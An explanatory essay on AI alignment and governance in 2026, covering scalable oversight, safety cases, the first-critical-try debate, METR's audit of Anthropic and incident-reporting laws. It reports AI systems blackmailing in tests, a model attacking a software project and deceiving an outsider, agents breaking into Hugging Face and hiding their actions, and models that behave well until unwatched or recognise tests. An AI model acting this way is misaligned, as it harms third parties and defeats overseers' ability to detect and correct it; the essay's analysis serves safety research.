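A training method generalises if its effects carry over to situations the training did not include. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses a system that learns to recognise forks to illustrate the difficulty. A new fork of a similar design is only slightly harder to recognise than the forks in training, but a two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much harder. Most tests of AI models are like the first case. For a well-behaved chatbot to also behave well if it ran the world, its training would have to generalise to an extreme version of the second.

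Kutasov and colleagues' result is impressive because the training covered giving advice, yet it generalised to resisting temptation. It may also be unusual. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues chose to report the methods that had generalised surprisingly well.

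The events of 2026 support Lindsey's caution. By May, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But in July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this and similar incidents partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, a different failure that success on the blackmail test had not prevented.

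Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports Anthropic's view that the blackmail came from stories about hostile AI. If that view is right, better stories should help in many situations at once. But *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* questions whether a trained character will last, arguing that newer models get more of their ability from training that rewards successful reasoning and less from imitating a character from text.

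### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

Training with rewards needs someone to grade the model's work. A grader who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one will reward both, and the problem gets worse as models surpass the people grading them. Researchers call the search for a solution "scalable oversight".

One proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues published in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The judge may be unable to find the one dangerous line in a long computer program, but checking a line that a debater has pointed out is much easier. Debate could still fail if the judge can't follow the explanation of why the line is dangerous.

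Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model, the adviser, argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two debaters. Many human judges went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. But these experiments made the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time, which an honest model would not do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) dropped that requirement and found that debate still helped a weaker judge grade a stronger model's answers.

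A weak supervisor may only need to point out flaws, which can be easier than solving the whole problem or deciding which solution is best. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model only wrote criticisms, and a stronger model learned from them. As training continued, the stronger model kept improving on tests of both reasoning and alignment.

These results concern fairly modest gaps in ability. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how well supervision works as the gap grows, using four games between a supervisor and a stronger model. They expressed the gap in Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger side would normally win about ten games in eleven, supervision succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in the debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other three. All the rates fell further as the supervised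 model became stronger.

Developers might avoid large gaps by having each generation of models supervise the next, but errors would then accumulate. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, a chain of ten steps would have a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰). For the chain to have a 90 per cent chance, each step would have to succeed 99 per cent of the time.

Another method is to grade each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. It works best in mathematics, where a grader can check each step, but long, open-ended tasks often have no steps that can be checked this way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to say which of these methods would be best for AI systems doing real work. Models are also writing down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without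 written reasoning.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight to train or run its products. Companies may be using it without saying so, but outsiders can't test undisclosed uses.

### Making the case that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. In 1990, the Drell panel wanted a similar burden of proof for nuclear weapons.

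The main claim in a safety case depends on several smaller ones. Suppose a company claims that its model will not cause a catastrophe by deceiving the people in charge of it. It might argue that nothing in the training rewards deception, that auditors would have detected a deceptive model, and that monitoring would catch any deception that began after release. Each claim needs its own evidence, and writing the argument down at least shows where the argument is weak. For the second claim, the company would need to know what share of deceptive models its auditors catch, and so far the only evidence comes from small trials.

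*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI researchers who adapted safety cases have misunderstood some of their foundations, and that a safety case should cover a system from development until after its release. It shows how this could work for deceptive models and for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record must already be safe. An AI company that had released several models without a disaster could easily make the same mistake.

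### Signs of a working remedy

One good sign would be accurate predictions made before training. Researchers who try many methods and then explain the best result may be explaining luck. A company could instead give an outside auditor a written forecast, for example that a new method will reduce harmful actions in long coding tasks from 4 per cent to below 1 per cent, while a copy trained without it will stay near 4 per cent. The auditor would then test both models. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, laid some of the groundwork in November 2026 when it published research on predicting the effects of additional training (Transluce's *Research*).

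A method should also keep working on new generations of models and at different companies. Kutasov and colleagues worked only on Anthropic's models, mostly smaller ones, and warn that other companies might get different results. Success over a few generations is limited evidence, because a method with a 45 per cent chance of failing on each new generation would still work on five in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If several companies used the same method, they would provide evidence faster and show whether the method depended on one company's way of training.

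The most demanding sign for a company would be a numerical limit on failures, with the release blocked if the model might exceed it. A company might promise not to release a model unless outsiders were 95 per cent confident that it did something severely harmful in fewer than one in 10,000 long tasks. That confidence would require about 30,000 tests without a severe failure. The outsiders would have to keep the tests secret, because a company that trained on similar cases could improve its score without making the model much safer. They would also need some assurance that the model did not recognise when it was being tested.

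### The try that has to work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that even all these signs together would prove little. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can study and correct a failure before an AI system is able to overpower humanity, but that afterwards there might be nobody left to do so. A method therefore has to work the first time it is used on a system that strong, when all the evidence for it has come from weaker ones.

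*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to losing a space probe. NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer 330 days into the flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel vapours had slowly leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had tested the probe on Earth, but they had not fully anticipated the conditions of a long flight through space, and nobody could bring the probe back for repair.

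Yudkowsky also expects the first alignment methods to be crude, and doubts that people will have found simple, reliable ones by the time they need them. In *AGI Ruin* he recalls that researchers used a complicated mathematical function in neural networks for decades before discovering that a much simpler one worked better.

Good behaviour in today's models does not refute this argument. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

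#### Would gradual progress help?

If AI improves in small steps, each new model will resemble the last, and developers can adjust their methods as they go. A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that they would still have to generalise from the safe period to the dangerous one. A dishonest bank clerk waiting for someone to leave the vault open will look honest until that happens, so knowing the clerk for longer would not help much, even if each day differs little from the one before.

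The clerk is a good comparison only if the model has a hidden aim and is waiting for a chance to act on it. If misalignment is more like carelessness, or a habit of finishing tasks by any means, it should show up early and often, as it did in the incidents of 2026. Small steps would then give people many opportunities to correct it.

People also disagree about how gradual progress will be. *The Problem* (MIRI's Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that computers went from never beating a professional at the board game Go to never losing to one within about a year. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of a rapid acceleration that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, puts the chance above 50 per cent.

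#### Can weaker systems teach enough?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that there may be a first try that has to work, but points out that people sometimes succeed on such tries. They landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after learning from situations that were less dangerous but similar enough. For instance, Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months earlier. The Mars example is also partly encouraging, because Mariner 9 was the first spacecraft that tried to enter orbit around Mars, and it succeeded in 1971.

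Whether AI is like this depends on whether developers can find a safe situation similar enough to the dangerous one. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) proposes a way to narrow the gap. Developers would first make a model follow instructions reliably where disobedience could do little harm, and make sure it was not pretending. They would then study how its behaviour generalises until they could predict what it would do when disobedience might succeed. Finally, they would give it good instructions. The plan depends on a science of generalisation that does not yet exist, but it would not require releasing a dangerous system to see what it does.

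Mechanize, which helps automate work with AI and so has a business interest in the question, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is unfalsifiable (*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*). The objection is fair if they count bad AI behaviour as evidence for their view but never count good behaviour against it. But an argument can be right even if it is hard to test, and nobody could safely test the effects of a full nuclear war either.

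#### Could AI do the research?

In July 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described a plan to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and have it work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the project 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured and set a target of mid-2027, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI disbanded the project's team in 2024, but others have continued the work.

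*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8. Each worked on one of ten problems, such as deception or flattery. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the results to improve its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten problems and largely preserved the models' other abilities. They also outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the AI researchers the humans' ideas as a starting point did not help.

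The AI researchers were improving scores on known tests, which is how Anthropic's earlier training had gone wrong. But their best methods also worked on a test that wasn't used to develop them, in separate audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Those methods are one of the closest things yet to a remedy that keeps working, although a superintelligence would differ from those models in far more than size.

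Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public tests could show whether a solution worked. Mathematics has the same advantage. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how AI agents at Resolution, an AI safety organisation, took about a week and an estimated $135,000 to write a computer-checked proof of a theorem that may help explain how training generalises. A computer can check the proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is trustworthy, but people would still have to judge whether the mathematics describes a real model correctly.

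Paul Christiano thinks that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Several approaches together might have better odds, unless they all failed for the same reason. In a public debate in August 2026, Yudkowsky told Irving that current institutions could not align superintelligence. Irving, now Resolution's chief scientist, strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

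#### What would change the odds

The two sides expect different things from the next few generations of models:

| What to observe | If weaker systems are a good guide | If the last step is different in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of how the next model will behave | Errors stay small as models improve | Errors jump when models gain new abilities |
| Models that believe they could escape correction | They behave as they do elsewhere | They behave well until the chance seems real |
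| Supervision by weaker models | It works across wider gaps in ability | It fails at some gap, however good the method |
| Alignment methods that AI researchers propose | They also pass tests kept secret from the AI | They pass known tests and fail secret ones |

The second row would be the most informative and the hardest to test, because testers would have to convince the model that a fake opportunity was real. If the model took the opportunity, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. A refusal would be ambiguous, because the model might be trustworthy or might have recognised the test.

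Success in the other three rows could not refute their argument either, because the argument is about a system that nobody has built. But those successes would count for more if a theory had predicted them than if they came from trial and error. Molina and Rowland could warn of ozone loss before anyone had observed it because they understood the reactions that would cause it. Alignment researchers do not yet have a theory that lets them reason so confidently from models they can test to models they can't.

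## Signs for AI: do institutions and incentives support action?

Like the smallpox vaccine, a working alignment method would protect nobody until it was used. Every company able to build a dangerous system would have to use it, including those that would rather release first. Whether they did would depend on who had the duty, money, information and motive to act.

| What someone must have | Sign of a managed risk | End of 2026 |
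|---|---|---|
| Duty | A law says who must assess the danger, report failures and stop if necessary, and regulators use it | The EU and California require assessments and reports, but outsiders can see little of the results |
| Money | The people who check companies have enough funds and don't depend on those companies | Small public institutes and non-profits check companies that earn billions of dollars a month |
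| Information | Outsiders can see the important evidence and publish it | One evaluator saw Anthropic's evidence but could not publish most of what it found most informative |
| Motive | A company gains more from making its system safe than from releasing it first | Likely for everyday faults that customers notice, doubtful for rare disasters |

### Shared science without a treaty

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They write a report every year and can add short briefs on urgent matters. They may not recommend policies or cover military AI, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

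The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the panel published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on this incident. According to the brief, the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic security. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

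By comparison, the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each round of reports, partly because governments review the drafts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the slower process also gives scientists time to find mistakes, and that the AI panel's briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports. Governments created the AI panel without agreeing on how its rules of procedure would be set.

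The ozone panels reported to the members of a treaty, who could respond by tightening a limit. The AI panel reports to a yearly Global Dialogue, which has no limits to tighten, and speed can't make up for that. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

The ozone treaty's technology panel also included many engineers from companies that used CFCs, and they could say which replacements already worked. On the AI panel, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the panel can stay free of their influence. But those companies often employ the people who know most about whether an alignment method works. The ozone engineers had the same conflict of interest, though their claims were easier to check because others could test whether a circuit board cleaned without CFCs worked.

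The AI panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. When governments faced the same problem with CFCs, they adopted limited controls and regular reviews before they had full proof.

### Who has to report what

Several governments now require developers of the strongest models to assess risks or report incidents.

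| Place | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
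| China | Pass a security assessment before offering many public AI services, and report serious network incidents within hours | Since 2023 and November 2025 |

Definitions matter as much as deadlines because they determine which incidents developers must report. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if this shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026, it injured nobody and deceived an outsider rather than Anthropic, so the law may not have required a report. The EU's definition is broader and includes serious damage to property. China's pre-release assessments deal largely with the content a service might show its users, and its incident rules cover networks rather than the behaviour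 of models.

It is hard to tell how well these laws work. Large developers have published the frameworks that California requires, but incident reports go confidentially to the state's emergency office, which won't publish anonymized yearly summaries until 2027. The European Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only a few months. The public therefore can't tell whether companies are reporting many dangerous near misses or almost nothing.

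The penalties also differ. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a company 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's recent rate of revenue. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, which California cannot do under its law. California's rules could still help by creating a written record, as the 1974 letter about unsafe nuclear weapons did, but that letter took 16 years to have its full effect.

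### What METR saw at Anthropic

A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties safeguards to stated levels of capability or risk. One such level in Anthropic's framework concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, people could have much less time to find and correct misalignment.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if the company observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues.

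METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models, investigated how close Anthropic was. From August to October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main public measurement was an index that combines scores on many tests.

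| Pace of improvement since October 2025 | Compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| The index, for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks this implies a far larger effect on individual researchers (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Progress also depends on computing power, which has not sped up in the same way, so doubling overall progress would require ideas for better training to arrive two to three times as fast. If finding ideas depends equally on labour and on computing power for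 experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra suggests about ten times, to allow for ideas getting harder to find. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a simple economic model, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times.

Readers can't check much of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is a real difficulty, because the details of how a company speeds up its research are evidence of danger but also show rivals how to do the same. METR had at least secured the right to reveal that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

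METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor of just under two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the twofold threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

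The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. "Less than two" was accurate for the central estimate, but it made Anthropic sound further from the threshold than its own staff believed. This was the second such dispute in 2026. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small survey of employees.

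On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in a document for investors that the threshold had been met. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on any current model. Acting on a forecast makes sense, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress shows up in test scores. But Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

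Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more monitoring and reporting. It plans to record critical steps in AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and systematically check its models' alignment. Its framework lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

AI lacks the kind of arrangement that produced the warning about asteroid 2024 YR4. Independent groups published the odds of an impact, and astronomers and governments had agreed beforehand when a warning was due. Anthropic, by contrast, owned the data used to judge it, decided whether it had crossed the threshold, and chose what outsiders could read. METR's investigation was still a large improvement on no outside investigation.

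### When rivals keep a secret together

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods.

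The companies were more secretive about some discoveries than others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two new attacks in detail in July, but neither affected any system in use. Publishing the methods in December could have helped criminals before anyone had time to replace the vulnerable systems.

Luckily, a replacement was available. The companies said the flaws do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both moved their own switch to those standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. People who look for new dangers ought to work this way. They should find the danger before others do, tell someone responsible, and give people time to apply a known remedy.

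But outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US government notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but not yet urgent, though nobody outside a small group can confirm that.

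The case is encouraging about cooperation between rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have also worked together on less dramatic problems. In 2025 they tested each other's public models for misalignment and other faults (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). In August 2026 they joined more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

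Neither company had to fall behind the other to do this. An AI company loses few customers by withholding a method for breaking codes, but it could lose many by delaying its best model. The cryptographic flaws also had a remedy, and nobody has one for misalignment in very capable systems. If both companies discovered that their best models were secretly misaligned, telling the government would be easier than delaying the models or fixing them.

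### Can developers sell safety?

DuPont could support limits on CFCs because they were only about 2 per cent of its sales and it expected to sell the replacements. Advanced AI is almost the whole business for Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to $895.4 billion of computing power. That is about 13 years of revenue at the same rate, so the company has to keep growing to pay for it.

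The organisations that check AI companies are tiny by comparison. METR's investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies of its kind, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025.

Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A business that pays for an AI programmer wants software that works, not software that merely passes the tests, so an AI developer that fixes this kind of misalignment has a better product. The incentive is weaker for failures that are rare, hard to see or harmful mainly to people other than the customer. A customer can't tell whether a model will attack a stranger once in a million tasks, and might not pay much more for one that won't. CFCs had the same problem, because a refrigerator worked equally well whether or not its coolant damaged the ozone layer. Regulation therefore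 had to create the market for substitutes.

A safeguard can also make a model less capable. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, and this cuts the model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 per cent. If the developer's previous model scored 30 per cent, the safeguard has eliminated a sixth of the possible gain, or 10 of 60 points.

A company in a competitive market might accept that loss, but the new model would still be far better at hacking than the old one. If the company published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with enough skill and computing power could try to train the missing knowledge back in. Such a safeguard protects against misuse, so what a company gives up for it is weak evidence of what it would have to give up for alignment. That could be much less, since one effective kind of training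 for Claude models needed very little text, or much more if a safe design turned out to be less capable.

Companies can also limit who gets a dangerous ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first reserve the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model for trusted testers. This let it sell the rest of the model widely. The danger from an AI system that might be misaligned can't be separated as neatly, because it wouldn't be confined to particular abilities.

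In a race, delay sets a company back more than any other safeguard. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest rival and spends three extra months on safety tests. If the rival does not wait, the company loses half its lead. If AI has doubled the pace of research, researchers also make as much progress in those three months as they used to make in six.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's documents for investors that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. These positions are consistent. Each country in the Montreal Protocol example similarly wanted all ten to cut CFCs but lost by cutting alone.

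Better safety methods can make a race more dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. Suppose a new method cuts the chance that a release causes a disaster from 2 to 1 per cent. If companies then feel safe enough to make three releases instead of one, the total risk rises to about 3 per cent. The safety work would be worth doing only if companies used it to reduce the risk rather than to go faster.

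### What an inspector could measure

A treaty could impose the same costs on every developer, but only if members could tell who was cheating. Scientists detected illegal CFC production by measuring the air, without needing access to factories. Training an AI model releases no comparable chemical, so inspectors would have to infer that training had taken place from chips, electricity use and records.

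The largest training runs are hard to hide. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second at best and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. At that practical speed, reaching the threshold would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With cooling, they would use around 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites could spot a data center that large, and power companies would know about it.

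Neither could tell what the chips were doing, because a data centre that answers customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one that trains a new model. Training is also becoming more efficient. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after three years the same model would take about 1,100 chips and 1.5 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide.

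Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect AI training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check the record. If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 30,000 registered chips, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 1,000, since (29/30)¹⁰⁰ is about 0.03. But the method can't find unregistered chips.

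*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines this kind of check with others. It describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Several imperfect checks could together be hard to evade, unless one trick defeated them all. Most of the technology has yet to be built or tested against people trying to cheat.

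Even perfect monitoring of chips would show how much training took place, not whether the resulting system was aligned. A treaty could limit the size of training runs or require tests before release, but it couldn't require alignment until someone could measure it.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many proposals for controlling AI borrow from the control of nuclear weapons, but critics think the two technologies are too different. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and collected the main objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has only one use. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, experts disagree about the danger, and nobody knows how fast it will advance.

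These objections count heavily against copying nuclear inspections. A country has to mine and enrich uranium, but someone can copy a finished AI model in minutes. The comparison with uranium works best for chips, which only a few factories can make.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the comparison fails. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, infer that China is unlikely to accept a plan that locks in an American lead in AI.

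Chips are an awkward basis for a treaty because the United States already restricts China's access to them, so a system for tracking them could look like export controls under another name. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and British experts, criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. It calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance, and describes China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

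American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which required no inspection and didn't make either side give up anything it wanted. Limits on training would require much more. Of the five conditions that helped governments agree after Chernobyl, AI clearly meets only one, which is that the harm could cross borders. The UN has an institution for AI, but it is new, the cause of misalignment is disputed, the two main governments are rivals, and there is no proven remedy.

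Sharing safety technology may be easier than agreeing on limits, though it also depends on trust. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that the United States could share simple nuclear safety ideas fairly freely, but sharing more complex devices required close technical cooperation that might expose secrets. A method for aligning a model could raise the same problem if it also revealed how to build a more capable one.

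### Could rules make things worse?

Some people oppose regulation or a treaty because they think the danger is exaggerated, but others have objections that would hold even if the danger were real. One is that limits restrain only the developers who obey them, so if careful developers slow down, a reckless one may build the first very powerful system. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited a similar argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

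Rules can also concentrate power. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than small ones, so a law that is expensive to follow may protect them from competition. A system that could detect every large training run would give whoever controlled it a lot of information about other countries' industries. Baker and colleagues favour developing such systems but warn that they need safeguards against abuse.

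If AI speeds up medical research, a pause of several years could also lead to the deaths of people whom a new treatment would have saved. Unlike a mistaken ban on CFCs, which would have wasted money, a mistaken ban on advanced AI might sacrifice benefits that no other technology could provide.

These objections are strongest against a permanent ban or a treaty that nobody can verify. They are much weaker against requiring companies to report serious incidents, because reporting doesn't slow research and gives rivals little help. Outside audits fall in between. METR's work didn't stop Anthropic from building anything, but it required the company to show outsiders information it considered valuable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) proposes that Congress subpoena the full findings as the next step. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without Anthropic's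 rivals seeing it, if Congress kept it secret.
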